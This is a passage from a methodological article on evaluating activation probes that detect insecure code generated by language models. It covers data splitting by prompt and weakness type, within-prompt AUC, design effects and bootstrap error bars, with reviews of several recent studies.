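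Keeping each group on one side of the split stops that leak, but the test set then contains less information than its size suggests. If the probe always gives copies the same score, *n* snippets in groups of sizes *cᵢ* contain only as much information as *n*²/Σ*cᵢ*² independent ones. For the 20 answers above, this is 400/172, or about 2.3. Confidence intervals should therefore come from resampling whole groups.

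There is a good case for keeping duplicates in the test set when the probe will monitor a deployed model. If the model writes the same vulnerable function in 12 of 20 answers, a monitor that misses it will fail often, but a deduplicated score would count the miss only once. Allamanis advises asking what data the tool will be used on. A monitor for new requests will be used on repeated programs, but not on ones whose labels it learned in training. Its test set should therefore include programs that duplicate each other, but none that duplicate training programs. The test programs should also be sampled at the temperature used in deployment.

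If the question is whether a model represents insecurity at all, frequency matters less, and it is better to give each distinct program equal weight. A builder can serve both purposes by keeping all copies, putting each group entirely in training or test, and reporting the test score with and without the weights. It is then worth searching again for close pairs between training and test. Tools such as SemHash, described in *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), can do this for text.

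Because of the prompt leak, the split also has to keep all samples from the same prompt together. If a duplicate group spans two prompts, all samples from both prompts belong on the same side of the split.

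## Splitting by prompt and scoring within prompts

Keeping all answers to a prompt on one side of the split stops the prompt leak if the prompts are independent requests. But prompts are often related, and a probe trained on one wording of a task can recognise another, so the builder first has to decide which prompts to keep together.

### Grouping related prompts

A workable procedure has four steps:

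1. Give each prompt an identifier and attach it to every answer, whichever model wrote it.
2. Link two prompts if one paraphrases the other, if both fill in the same template, or if any of their answers are near-duplicates.
3. Treat every set of linked prompts as one group, including prompts linked only through others.
4. Assign whole groups at random until the test set holds about a fifth of the snippets.

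The third step finds connected components. If prompts A and B share a template, and an answer to B nearly repeats an answer to C, all three stay together, even if A and C have nothing obvious in common. The template has to be specific to the task. If every prompt opens with "Write a function that", linking on that phrase would put the whole dataset into one group.

In the worked example, each task has a Python prompt and a JavaScript prompt that belong in the same group, so the 120 prompts form at most 60 groups. With 60 groups, a test set of one fifth contains 12 tasks, or 24 prompts and 480 snippets.

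A search for similar wording can miss a family of related prompts, as the amplified prompts in SecureForge show. Einstein and colleagues took 250 prompts that had produced flawed code and had a language model rewrite each one repeatedly, starting each time from the latest accepted version rather than the original. They asked it for a meaningfully different task that needed the same libraries and skills. After three warm-up steps, they ran 32 more per prompt. The final collection has 80,000 prompts, which is consistent with 32 steps for each of the 250 original prompts, repeated for each of their ten models.

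The first and last prompts in such a chain may share few words, so the builder should store the original seed with every prompt and keep all its descendants on the same side of the split. Chains can also contain exact repeats, because the old prompt stays for another step when the method rejects a rewrite. Because the method favours rewrites that lead to more vulnerable code, the answers to a whole family will often share a label. Splitting a family between train and test would then bring back the prompt leak, even if each prompt's own answers stayed together. For their evaluation, Einstein and colleagues used 250 other prompts, generated from different CWE examples.

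Sometimes nearly all of a probe's data comes from one family, as with the altered prompts that Sternfeld and colleagues used. Keeping that family together would leave almost nothing to test on. One could instead hold out token positions, keeping all 18 alterations of a word on the same side of the split. This would test the probe on typos in new places. Testing it on new requests would require training on several tasks at once.

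Different models' answers to the same prompt can also be near-duplicates. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) analysed 3,500 programs that seven models wrote for the same 500 prompts at temperature 0. All seven models wrote C code that multiplied two numbers to get a memory allocation size without checking that the product would fit. A dataset builder who pools such programs usually runs them all through one model, because activations from different models are not comparable. Near-copies written by different models then get similar activations. If the builder groups programs by model and prompt together, one model's version can end up in the training set and another's in the test set. Grouping by prompt alone keeps all versions in the same set.

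### Choosing the layer inside the training set

Besides the split, a researcher must choose the probe's layer, the pooling (averaging the activations over all tokens or taking only the last one), and the regularisation (the penalty on large weights). If they pick the combination with the best test score, that score will overestimate the probe's performance. For example, if 32 layers all have a true AUC of 0.5, and their measured AUCs have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best layer will score about 0.60 on average. Neighbouring layers have similar errors, so the real effect is smaller, but not zero.

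The remedy is nested selection. The researcher sets the test groups aside and divides the training groups into, say, five folds, then trains each candidate on four folds and scores it on the fifth, repeating this until each fold has been held out once. The researcher then trains the candidate with the best average score on the whole training set and tests it once. Any other step that learns from data, such as centring or compressing the activations, also has to use only the training part.

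The inner folds used to choose the probe's layer and penalty need the same grouping by prompt as the outer split. If samples from the same prompt fall in different folds, the selection will favour layers where prompts are easy to recognise and penalties weak enough to allow memorisation. The final test would still be fair, but the probe would be badly chosen.

Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, used grouping at both levels. The data were human-written Python functions from SVEN, so the groups were software projects, not prompts. For three of five language models, the AUC on the held-out projects was within 0.02 of the cross-validation AUC used to choose the layer and pooling. For the other two, it fell from 0.846 to 0.771 and 0.787. With 152 test functions, the standard error of an AUC is about 0.04, so part of those drops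 may be due to chance.

Other studies select a layer or probe and score it on the same data, or may have done so. Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, grouped their folds by problem but reported the best layer's score without a further holdout, which they list as a limitation. Yan and Yao trained each probe for 200 passes over the data and kept the version that did best on the held-out 20% of pairs. If their reported accuracies come from the same 20%, they are somewhat too high, even without leakage between pairs.

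### What a new prompt still gives away

A probe can score well on unseen prompts by learning which kinds of task the model tends to answer insecurely. Blain and Noiseux's study used 100 prompts in each of five categories. Averaged over the seven models, the share of vulnerable programs was 25% for cryptography, 44% for authentication, 56% for input handling, 67% for memory allocation and 87% for integer arithmetic. By the earlier formula for unequal classes, a score that depends only on the category would have an AUC of 0.74. Splitting by prompt would not lower this AUC, because all five categories would appear in both the training and test sets.

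The same issue affects Di Cicco's probe, which predicted, before the model wrote any code, whether that code would pass its tests. The probe's 444 tasks come from the benchmark LiveCodeBench. In each of 50 random splits, Di Cicco chose the layer and the penalty by cross-validation within the training tasks, so the AUC of 0.881 does not come from picking the best layer on the test data. The chosen layer varied, with layer 30 chosen in 16 splits and layer 29 in 13, but the eight candidate layers had almost the same cross-validation scores, between 0.873 and 0.878.

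The probe may still have been detecting hard tasks. Prompt length explains little of the result, since the AUC was 0.842 after adjusting for length. Length alone gave an AUC of 0.657, and three nonlinear models trained on length did no better. But the study did not adjust for the tasks' difficulty tiers, which are easy, medium and hard.

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) shows that such features can predict success on new problems without any information about the attempt itself. Its baseline for mathematics problems used the benchmark's difficulty rating, the topic, five simple counts from the problem text and the identity of the model. On held-out problems, it predicted whether a long attempt would succeed with an AUC of 0.83. Adding 15 measures of the model's internal computation early in its answer raised the AUC to 0.85, with a 95% interval for the gain of −0.054 to +0.167.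 The test used only 17 problems, so it could not rule out a moderate gain.

This kind of prediction is enough for some purposes. For example, a company could use a probe that recognises risky requests to send them to a human reviewer before any code exists. But we cannot conclude from the probe's AUC that the model represents a particular program as vulnerable.

### Within-prompt AUC

To test for that, we compare only answers to the same prompt. If a prompt has *v* vulnerable and *s* secure samples, its AUC is

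AUC for one prompt = (pairs where the vulnerable sample scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) / (v × s)

The within-prompt AUC is the average over all prompts that have samples of both kinds. Anything that depends only on the prompt, such as its topic, length or difficulty, is the same for both samples in a pair, so it cannot help tell them apart.

Here is an invented test on four prompts that the probe has never seen. From its training tasks, the probe has learned that database and shell code is often vulnerable, and it gives every answer to a prompt the same score:

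| Test prompt | Vulnerable | Secure | Score of every answer | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a user in a database | 18 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Ping a list of machines | 14 | 6 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Return an uploaded file | 6 | 14 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hash a password | 2 | 18 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| All four pooled | 40 | 40 | | 0.85 |

The pooled test has 40 × 40 = 1,600 pairs. Of these, 240 compare two answers to the same prompt, and all of them are ties. In the other 1,360, the vulnerable answer scores higher 1,240 times, or 91% of the time. Bulut writes the general relation as

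pooled AUC = λ × within + (1 − λ) × between

where λ is the share of pairs that come from the same prompt. Here it gives 0.15 × 0.50 + 0.85 × 0.91 = 0.85.

λ shrinks quickly as the number of prompts grows. In the worked example's test set, with 24 prompts and vulnerability rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, only about 2.6% of the pairs would come from the same prompt. A probe that ranked siblings perfectly would have a pooled AUC just 0.013 higher than one that ranked them at random, if both did equally well between prompts. Pooled AUC is therefore almost unaffected by how well a probe ranks siblings, which is the ability we want to measure.

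Bulut found a gap in real data like the one in the table. An earlier study, using one attempt per problem, had reported that a probe on a model's activations after four tokens of reasoning could predict whether its answer would be right, with an AUC of 0.84. Bulut repeated the setup on a public collection with 256 attempts at each of 128 math problems and got a pooled AUC of 0.849. Within the 22 problems that had enough of both right and wrong attempts, the same probe had an AUC of 0.496 (95% interval 0.466 to 0.527).

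A probe trained on pooled data may overlook a within-prompt signal because differences between prompts are so much larger. Both Bulut and Miglani et al. therefore also trained probes on centred activations, subtracting each problem's average activation. For a linear probe, only centring the training data affects the within-prompt AUC, because centring the test data shifts all of a prompt's scores equally and doesn't change their order. Bulut's centred probe was still at chance after four tokens and reached an AUC of 0.556 after 32. In a further check, most of the signal came from three of the 22 problems, and in two of those the right attempts were four to six times as long as the wrong ones.

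Sampled code can give a clearer result. Miglani and colleagues studied diffusion language models, which write a program by repeatedly revising a partly hidden text, and tested whether probes could distinguish attempts that pass their tests from attempts that fail. The within-problem AUC was 0.842 for DiffuCoder-7B and 0.677 for Qwen2.5-Coder, which writes one token at a time. Simple measures of the models' own confidence did about as well, at 0.838 and 0.703. The probes predicted correctness, not security. The probe scores are also probably a little high because they come from the best layer.

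*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports that, for question answering with ten answers per question, the probe's AUC within questions was well above chance but below its overall AUC on every dataset. Counting how often the model gave each answer worked about as well as the probe.

#### Which prompts count, and how much

Only prompts with both kinds of answer enter the within-prompt AUC, and these may be few. When Miglani and colleagues sampled five attempts per task from DiffuCoder, only 19 of 120 tasks had both passes and failures. For Qwen2.5-Coder, with eight attempts per task, 56 of 180 did. In a security dataset, the score excludes every prompt that the model always answers insecurely, so it may miss the model's most serious recurring flaws. A report should therefore give the number of remaining prompts as well as the score.

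A simple average over prompts gives a prompt with 1 vulnerable and 19 secure answers the same weight as one with 10 of each, although the first prompt's score depends on a single vulnerable program. Weighting each prompt by its number of pairs reduces this noise, but the evenly divided prompts then dominate the average. In Bulut's data, pair weighting gave 0.515, while the 0.496 above came from weighting each problem by its number of failures. The difference is small, but it's best to fix the weights before seeing the results.

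The pairwise win-rate is the share of vulnerable–secure pairs in which the vulnerable member scores higher, with ties counted as half. It equals the pair-weighted within-prompt AUC when computed over every pair of siblings. Using only one pair per prompt makes it easier to explain and weights prompts equally, but uses less of the data. Wiryadi compares vulnerable functions with their fixes using a win-rate that drops ties.

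#### What within-prompt scoring leaves open

Within-prompt scoring still requires a split by prompt. If a test program has a near-copy in the training set, the probe can match it to that copy and rank it correctly against other programs from the same prompt. Splitting by prompt prevents this, and scoring within prompts removes the effect of what the probe can infer from the prompt.

Siblings can also differ in ways that have little to do with the label's meaning. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* compares one correct and one incorrect answer to the same question, before either has stated its result. The probe scored the correct answer higher in 74% of pairs. A classifier using only weighted word counts from the same 48 tokens reached 75% on the 73 held-out pairs. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the correct answer stated its result later than the incorrect one 78% of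 the time, so timing may explain part of the signal. For code, the corresponding baselines are program length and a classifier on the program's tokens, scored on the same pairs.

As explained earlier, a probe that reads the last token of the prompt always has a within-prompt AUC of 0.5, whatever the model represents. This is a useful check on the software, because a program that breaks ties by row order instead of counting each as half can return anything from 0 to 1.

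A dataset with one sample per prompt, like Di Cicco's, has no pairs to compare within a prompt, so λ is zero and the within-prompt AUC is undefined. The best available test is then to measure how much adding the activations improves a strong baseline that uses only the prompt.

Some builders may want to use a prompt's own vulnerability rate as such a baseline. On 192,315 DeepSeek-R1 answers to mathematics problems, Bulut predicted each answer's correctness from the success rate of the other answers to the same problem, and got an AUC of 0.873. Usually there was only one other answer. This baseline is useful for pooled scores, but within a prompt its AUC is exactly 0, not 0.5. Leaving out a vulnerable answer lowers the rate among the rest, so every vulnerable answer gets a lower score than every secure one.

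### Error bars

The 480 test snippets of the worked example come from only 24 prompts. If the probe misjudges one answer to a prompt, it will probably misjudge others too. The intra-prompt correlation, written ρ, measures this tendency. It is 0 if siblings are no more alike than other snippets and 1 if the probe is always right or always wrong on a whole prompt. With *m* samples per prompt, the usual correction is the design effect:

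design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of snippets by the design effect gives the number of independent snippets that would carry as much information. For 20 samples per prompt and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so the 480 snippets are equivalent to about 46 independent ones.

Suppose the probe's accuracy is 0.75. Treating all 480 snippets as independent gives a 95% interval of 0.71 to 0.79. Accounting for the design effect widens it to 0.62 to 0.88. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) found in simulations that accurate intervals for grouped texts also need the right degrees of freedom. Here, that means basing the margin on 24 prompts instead of 480 snippets, which widens the interval slightly more.

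The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, but measured correlations can also require large corrections. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, is the same size as the worked example, with 2,400 answers and an average of 20 per prompt. Its measured correlation was 0.258, which gives a design effect of 5.90 and leaves the equivalent of 407 independent answers.

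A builder can estimate the design effect from the test results. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) divides the observed variance of the per-item rates by the variance expected from independent samples. For an accuracy of 0.75 and 20 samples per prompt, the expected variance is 0.75 × 0.25 / 20, or about 0.0094. If the observed accuracies vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.31, their variance is about ten times larger, so the design effect is about ten. When the measure is how often the probe flags a snippet, the calculation should treat vulnerable and secure snippets separately. Otherwise a good probe's flags seem highly correlated within prompts merely because some prompts have more vulnerable answers.

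The design effect is still an approximation. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calls it a first-order heuristic when it is used to replace the sample size in a formula for proportions, and recommends a model in which each prompt has its own rate. For an AUC, which compares snippets across prompts, resampling is easier.

#### Resampling prompts

To bootstrap over prompts, the researcher draws 24 prompts at random, with replacement, from the 24 in the test set, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The researcher includes all of a prompt's snippets each time it is drawn, computes the AUC, repeats the process a few thousand times, and takes the range of the middle 95% of the results.

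When prompts are resampled with replacement for a bootstrap interval, a prompt drawn twice has to be counted twice. Miglani and colleagues report that their code merged repeated draws, and they therefore make no claims about statistical significance. The error is easy to make, because selecting the rows whose prompt is in the drawn list returns each row only once. With 24 prompts, a draw contains about 15 different ones on average, and counting each only once makes the interval for a within-prompt average about a quarter too narrow.

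If the split grouped prompts into families, the bootstrap should resample whole families. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives the same advice for language-model benchmarks that ask several questions about one passage or translate one question into several languages. In the worked example, the Python and JavaScript versions of a task would form one family, leaving 12 families, which is too few for a reliable interval.

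Grouped cross-validation helps here because each of the 60 tasks is in a test fold once. However, it trains a separate probe for each fold, and scores from different probes may not be on the same scale, so pooling them can distort the AUC. The within-prompt AUC avoids this problem because one probe scores all the answers to a prompt.

A hierarchical bootstrap also resamples the snippets within each drawn prompt. Anglin found it more accurate than drawing whole groups when each group had a moderate number of texts, but too conservative when groups had only a few.

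Repeating the random split many times does not measure how much a result would vary with new tasks. Di Cicco reports an AUC of 0.881 ± 0.008, but that margin is for the average over 50 splits of the same 444 tasks. The model solved about 178 of those tasks and failed 266, and a standard formula for the AUC's uncertainty then gives about ±0.035 for a new set of tasks. The probe's lead over prompt length is much larger than that, so the conclusion that the probe does better still holds.

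To compare two layers or two models, the researcher should compute the difference in AUC within each bootstrap draw and report the interval for that difference. Both are usually scored on the same prompts, so a hard prompt lowers both scores and its effect partly cancels in the difference. *Who Gets Named* notes that applying the design effect to such a comparison would correct in the wrong direction.

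### More prompts or more samples

Suppose a builder can afford 480 test snippets. The table shows what different designs provide, with ρ at 0.5 and vulnerability rates spread evenly between 0 and 1:

| Prompts | Samples per prompt | Equivalent independent snippets | Prompts with both labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 20 | 46 | 22 |
| 48 | 10 | 87 | 39 |
| 96 | 5 | 160 | 64 |
| 240 | 2 | 320 | 80 |
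| 480 | 1 | 480 | 0 |

For accuracy, adding prompts is clearly better than sampling more answers from the same 24, which would barely help. Five samples per prompt would already be equivalent to 40 independent snippets, and no number of samples could raise that above 24/ρ, or 48.

The within-prompt AUC is more precise with more samples per prompt. If a probe ranks a prompt's answers at random, the AUC for a prompt with *v* vulnerable and *s* secure answers has a standard deviation of √((v + s + 1)/(12vs)). This is 0.13 for ten of each and 0.5 for one of each. Averaging over 22 prompts with ten of each gives a standard error of 0.028, while averaging over 80 prompts with one of each gives 0.056.

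This calculation assumes that siblings are distinct programs and that the probe works equally well on every prompt. Extra samples are less valuable when they include near-duplicates or when the probe's performance varies between prompts, as in Bulut's results, where three problems held most of the signal. Five to ten samples per prompt is a reasonable compromise for a dataset that has to support both measures. New prompts take more work to produce than new samples, and paraphrasing existing ones doesn't solve the problem, because paraphrases belong to one family and together count as little more than one prompt.

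### Matching the split to the question

| Test | What is new | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | Only the sample | How well will the probe do on more answers to the same prompts? |
| Split by prompt | The wording | How well will it do on requests that may rephrase familiar ones? |
| Split by prompt family | The task | How well will it do on new tasks of familiar kinds? |
| Family split with within-prompt AUC | The task, with the prompt held constant | Can it tell a vulnerable answer to a new request from a secure one? |
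| One sample per prompt, read before the answer | The task | Can it predict which new requests the model will answer insecurely? |

A random split is right for the kind of monitor mentioned earlier, which sees only answers to the prompts it trained on. Even then, the probe should beat a list of how often each prompt has produced vulnerable code, since that list needs no activations. The random-split score no longer applies if the model changes or new prompts come in.

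## Holding out weakness types

A split by prompt family tests a probe on new tasks, but the weakness types in those tasks are also in its training data. In the worked example, a probe could do well by learning six separate warning signs, one for each CWE, such as a database query built by joining strings. To check whether the probe has learned anything that applies to insecure code more generally, the builder has to leave a whole weakness type out of the training data and test the probe on it.

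### Rotating the held-out weakness

The builder of the worked example might first set aside all 400 path traversal snippets, train the probe on the other 2,000 snippets, which cover five CWEs, and test it once on path traversal. They then return path traversal to the training data, set aside SQL injection, and repeat until each CWE has been the test set once. To choose the layer and penalty, they can hold out each of the five training CWEs in turn, which favours settings that work on new weaknesses.

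When the builder holds out a weakness type, the secure snippets for that type have to be held out along with the vulnerable ones. A secure program has no weakness, so the builder labels it with the CWE that its prompt targets. If the builder held out only the vulnerable path traversal snippets, the probe could learn from the secure ones left in the training set that code for opening files is always safe, and would then misjudge the test snippets.

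Each held-out CWE also needs its own AUC, because models produce some weaknesses much more often than others. On the prompts that Yan and Yao used for evaluation, CodeQL flagged 5.9% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers for improper certificate validation, 32.9% for path traversal, 51.0% for code injection, 54.9% for cross-site scripting and 64.7% for unsafe deserialisation. Suppose a probe learns only the average vulnerable share of its training data and gives every test snippet that number as its score. Leaving out a weakness with a high share lowers the training average, so the most vulnerable CWE gets the lowest scores. With equal numbers of snippets per CWE, pooling the five tests would give an AUC of 0.27, while evaluating each CWE separately would give 0.5. Computing AUC within each prompt also avoids this problem.

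A low score on a held-out CWE may only mean that the flaw is hard to detect. To check this, the builder needs a reference probe trained on the same number of snippets, including some from that CWE's prompts, and tested on snippets from the rest of its prompts. The gap between the two probes' scores estimates how much the score drops because the CWE was absent from training.

Holding out each of six CWEs in turn gives only six AUCs, however many snippets each CWE has. If their standard deviation is 0.08, the 95% interval for their average is about ±0.08. The interval is only approximate, because any two of the training sets share four CWEs.

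### Which weaknesses count as new

The CWE catalogue arranges narrow entries beneath broad ones. SQL injection (CWE-89), operating-system command injection (CWE-78) and cross-site scripting (CWE-79) all fall under CWE-74, the general entry for injection. In each case, a program passes outside text to something that interprets it as commands or markup. Holding out one of the three therefore tests a probe on a weakness closely related to the two it trained on. *From Generalist to Specialist* (2024) similarly notes that a classifier trained on a single CWE may partly recognise related ones. Its examples of related CWEs are out-of-bounds reads, out-of-bounds writes and the broader entry for memory-buffer errors.

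Holding out a whole family is a stricter test, but researchers group weaknesses into families differently. *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory* (2026) describes sorting 45 CWEs into nine categories based on the catalogue. Sternfeld and colleagues instead sorted weaknesses by their usual fix into the two groups described earlier, missing input checks and unsafe local choices.

In the worked example, that second scheme puts SQL injection, command injection, path traversal and cross-site scripting in one family and weak cryptography in the other. Unsafe deserialisation could go in either, because outside data reaches a dangerous function, as in the first family, but the repair is often a single safer call. In 71% of Yan and Yao's pairs for this weakness, the secure program differed mainly by such a substitution. The figure for cross-site scripting was 32%, and an added check was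 more common. The builder can run the test with deserialisation in each family and report both results.

Activations offer another way to decide which weakness types count as distinct. Melo and colleagues trained probes to separate weakness types, and the AUC was above 0.85 for most pairs but only 0.58 to 0.72 for similar memory errors. If a probe can barely separate two CWEs, it makes little sense to treat one as new after training on the other.

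A program can also have several flaws. For example, a web page that pastes a visitor's name into both a database query and its HTML is open to SQL injection and cross-site scripting. *SecPI* (2026), a paper on training models to write safer code, used two clusters in its experiment, injection and memory safety. It admitted a training problem only if all of the problem's CWEs fell in the training cluster.

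To apply that rule to sampled code, the builder has to run the analyser's rules for every CWE on every program. If the builder checks only for the flaw the prompt targets, a program labelled secure in the cross-site scripting data could still contain the SQL injection that the test is meant to hold out.

Fixed datasets also contain wrong CWE labels. Li and colleagues compared seven datasets with the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's public register, and found 12,127 entries whose CWE labels differed from the register's. Only 43% of DiverseVul's labels matched. Holding out a weakness type by its original label could therefore leave many examples of it in the training set.

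### One probe for all weaknesses, or one for each

This test needs a pooled probe, one trained to separate vulnerable from secure code across many weaknesses. In *REVA*, Lbath and Amini (2026) trained such a probe on PrimeVul, whose C and C++ functions cover 121 CWEs. Yan and Yao trained a separate probe for each CWE, and Sternfeld and colleagues trained one for each combination of model, language and CWE. A probe trained only on SQL injection can't be tested this way, because holding out that weakness would leave no training data. Applying the probe to command injection still shows whether the two weaknesses share a feature.

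Separate probes are harder to use as a monitor because nobody knows in advance which flaw to look for. Running all six and raising an alarm if any one fires produces more false alarms. If each probe wrongly flags 5% of secure programs and the probes' errors are independent, the six together wrongly flag 26%.

The most common weaknesses tend to dominate a pooled probe. Cross-site scripting and path traversal make up 72% of Yan and Yao's same-prompt pairs, so a probe trained on all the pairs would mostly learn those two weaknesses unless the builder gave each CWE equal weight.

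A pooled probe can also score fairly well without finding anything the weaknesses have in common. Suppose the model represents each of four CWEs along its own direction, at right angles to the others, and a probe for any one of them would reach an AUC of 0.90. If the noise is normally distributed and equal in all directions, the best pooled probe weights the four directions equally. This halves each CWE's signal relative to the noise and lowers the AUC on each to 0.74. Only testing on a held-out weakness shows that the probe combines four separate detectors, because its AUC is 0.5 on a fifth CWE with its own direction.

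### Wiryadi's test on real vulnerabilities

The most direct test of this kind uses human-written code. It starts from the probes described earlier, which Wiryadi trained for five models on SVEN's Python functions, grouped by project. The training functions covered path traversal, command injection, cross-site scripting and SQL injection.

Wiryadi then applied the probes, without retraining, to PatchEval. Wei and colleagues built this benchmark in 2025 from disclosed vulnerabilities in real software, to test how well language models repair them. Of its Python vulnerabilities, 234 shared no CWE label with the training data, and 169 shared at least one.

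On held-out SVEN functions, the AUC ranged from 0.77 to 0.85 across the five models. For the 147 vulnerabilities of new types that were fixed by changing only one function, the probes scored the vulnerable version higher than the fixed one 61 to 67% of the time. Every model's 95% interval was above the 50% expected from guessing.

These two results measure different things, so the gap between them can't be read as a steep drop. The AUC compares each vulnerable function with every secure one, most of them unrelated to it, while the win-rate compares a function only with its own repaired version. The functions also come from another dataset, and that alone can lower a score. Lbath and Amini did not hold out any CWE, yet their probe's accuracy fell from 66.2% in cross-validation to 60.0% on PrimeVul's test set, which contains newer code.

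Wiryadi's appendix gives win-rates on PatchEval for both familiar and new weakness types, which allows a fairer comparison. These win-rates include fixes that changed several functions, for which Wiryadi averaged the score differences.

| Model | Familiar CWEs | New CWEs | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 75.9% | 66.4% | 9.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 79.8% | 69.4% | 10.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 64.5% | 61.6% | 2.9 |
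| Devstral-Small | 67.1% | 64.7% | 2.4 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 66.3% | 66.7% | −0.4 |

The average drop is 5 points. At these sample sizes, each drop has a standard error of 4 to 5 points, so only the drops for the two Qwen models are clearly larger than chance would explain. All five models were tested on the same vulnerabilities, so their results are not independent.

These drops could overstate or understate the effect of a weakness type being new. The new types may be harder to detect, and no reference probe was trained on them to check this. But Wiryadi excluded only exact label matches, so a vulnerability labelled CWE-77, the general entry for command injection, would count as new even though it is the direct parent of CWE-78. Close relatives like this would make the drop look too small.

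The models did worse when Wiryadi asked them directly whether each function was vulnerable. On the 147 single-function cases, their written answers were the same for both versions 72 to 97% of the time. The probability they assigned to "yes" was more informative, but it was higher for the vulnerable version in only 34 to 58% of cases, depending on the model and prompt. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, the probe's lead was statistically significant for only one of the five.

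### Ranking pairs and labelling single functions

Melo and colleagues found a much larger gap between the two kinds of measure on the same C code. Their probes separated vulnerable from secure functions with an AUC of at most 0.648, but a single direction in the activations ranked most vulnerable functions above their own fixes.

To find this direction, they averaged the activations of the vulnerable training functions at one layer and subtracted the average for the secure ones. Call the result *d*. For a test pair with activations *v* (vulnerable) and *s* (secure), the ranking is correct if

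(v − s)·d > 0

On their main dataset of 1,618 pairs, this held for 87 to 88% of pairs at most layers and 70% at the last layer. The other two datasets gave similar results, and small and large models averaged within a few points of each other.

An invented example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose one vulnerable function scores 5.4 along *d* and its fix 5.0, while another scores 7.1 and its fix 6.8. The vulnerable version scores higher in each pair, but no cut-off separates the vulnerable functions from the secure ones, because the second fix scores higher than the first vulnerable function. Each function has its own baseline, which depends on what it does and how its authors write, and comparing the two versions of a function cancels that baseline.

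We can estimate how much the baselines must vary. If a fix lowers the score by μ on average, with standard deviation τ, and baselines have standard deviation σ, then for normally distributed scores

win-rate = Φ(μ/τ) and AUC = Φ(μ/√(2σ² + τ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A win-rate of 0.875 and an AUC of 0.648 fit a σ of about 1.8μ. Baselines therefore vary nearly twice as much as the typical difference that a fix makes.

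Lbath and Amini's results fit the same pattern. Their probe labelled both versions of a function correctly in 22.3% of pairs and reversed the labels in 2.3%. In the remaining three-quarters, it gave both versions the same label. When it gave them different labels, it was right 91% of the time. These are probably the pairs with the widest gaps in score, so the figure would be lower for all pairs.

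A probe used as a monitor has to score each new program without a repaired version to compare it with. Melo and colleagues suggest code review as a better use, because each proposed change comes with the code before and after it. With sampled code, other answers to the same prompt could serve as the comparison, but ranking them does not help when all of them are vulnerable.

#### Transfer between families

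Melo and colleagues also computed *d* from one family of weaknesses and tested it on another. The four families were memory safety, injection, resource management and information disclosure. On average, the direction ranked 83.9% of pairs in the other family correctly. The memory-safety direction, for instance, ranked 80.0% of resource-leak pairs correctly. Combinations involving injection scored lower, at 70 to 75%.

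The average seems slightly too high for these ranges. Four families make twelve combinations, and if injection reached at most 75% in only three of them and nothing exceeded 87%, the average could be at most 83.4%. The average also covers every layer, including the weak last one, so it may understate transfer in the better layers. Transfer is still far above chance. The lower figures for injection matter for Wiryadi's test because three of its four training weaknesses were forms of injection, though in Python instead of C.

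Some of the agreement could come from shared repositories. Melo and colleagues kept each pair together but do not describe grouping by repository or commit, so pairs from one repository could fall in both training and test. Lbath and Amini measured a similar effect, finding that cross-validation accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.7 points when they kept whole projects together. Their ordinary folds already kept each commit's functions together, so the effect could be larger where one commit's pairs can end up in different folds.

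The more serious doubt is that the direction *d* may partly distinguish code before an edit from code after it, because the secure function in every pair is an edited version of the vulnerable one. Melo and colleagues acknowledge this and say that ruling it out would require pairs from ordinary edits, such as refactoring, which are scarce for C. An edit signal would transfer very well between weakness types, because the fixes for all of them are edits.

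Length could have a similar effect. Vulnerable functions in the main dataset are 20% longer on average than secure ones. Removing the effect of length left the AUC for single functions at 0.64 to 0.66. But this is weak evidence that length doesn't explain the 87 to 88% figure, because a small, consistent difference in length would help much more in ranking a function against its own fix than in comparing unrelated functions.

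### Explaining a drop on new weaknesses

If a probe does worse on a weakness type held out of training, it may have learned a shortcut from the training data. Secure versions of injection code, for example, often call a function that escapes special characters. A probe that detects such calls would fail on weak cryptography, where the secure program has nothing to escape.

A second possibility is that the model represents different weaknesses separately, as in the four-direction example. Yan and Yao's results partly support this. Their best layer was between the 9th and 11th for four weaknesses but the last for certificate validation. They also trained probes on single attention heads, the units within a layer that pass information between tokens. For certificate validation, 960 of the 1,024 heads reached 65% accuracy, while none did for path traversal. But the best layer can differ between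 datasets for other reasons, and leakage between pairs may have inflated the accuracies.

The training set may also be too small. *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* reports 50 to 150 data points per weakness for its probes on SVEN, few enough for a probe to memorise. The number of weaknesses also matters, because four CWEs give a probe only four examples of what different weaknesses have in common.

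These causes predict different results when the builder changes the training data:

| Cause | Training on the held-out CWE itself | More prompts from the same CWEs | More CWEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | May help, possibly through another shortcut | Little gain | Gain if the shortcut fails on the added CWEs |
| Separate features | Clear gain | Little gain | Gain mainly from related CWEs |
| Too few examples | Gain if there are enough prompts | Gain | Gain |

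The builder can separate the effect of more weakness types from the effect of more data by keeping the total number of snippets fixed, for example by comparing 800 snippets from two CWEs with 800 from five. A classifier that sees only the program's tokens can help check for shortcuts. If it does well on the training weaknesses and fails on the new one in the same way as the probe, the probe is more likely to be relying on a shortcut.

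The published results suggest that weakness types do not have fully separate features. If they did, a probe would rank only about half of the pairs correctly on a new weakness, but Wiryadi's probes ranked 62 to 69% correctly across all 234 vulnerabilities, and Melo and colleagues' directions did better. In both studies, the signal that carries over between weakness types could reflect either editing or insecurity. A probe that shows no drop on new weaknesses may therefore still rely on a shortcut that all of them share.

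### The same test on sampled code

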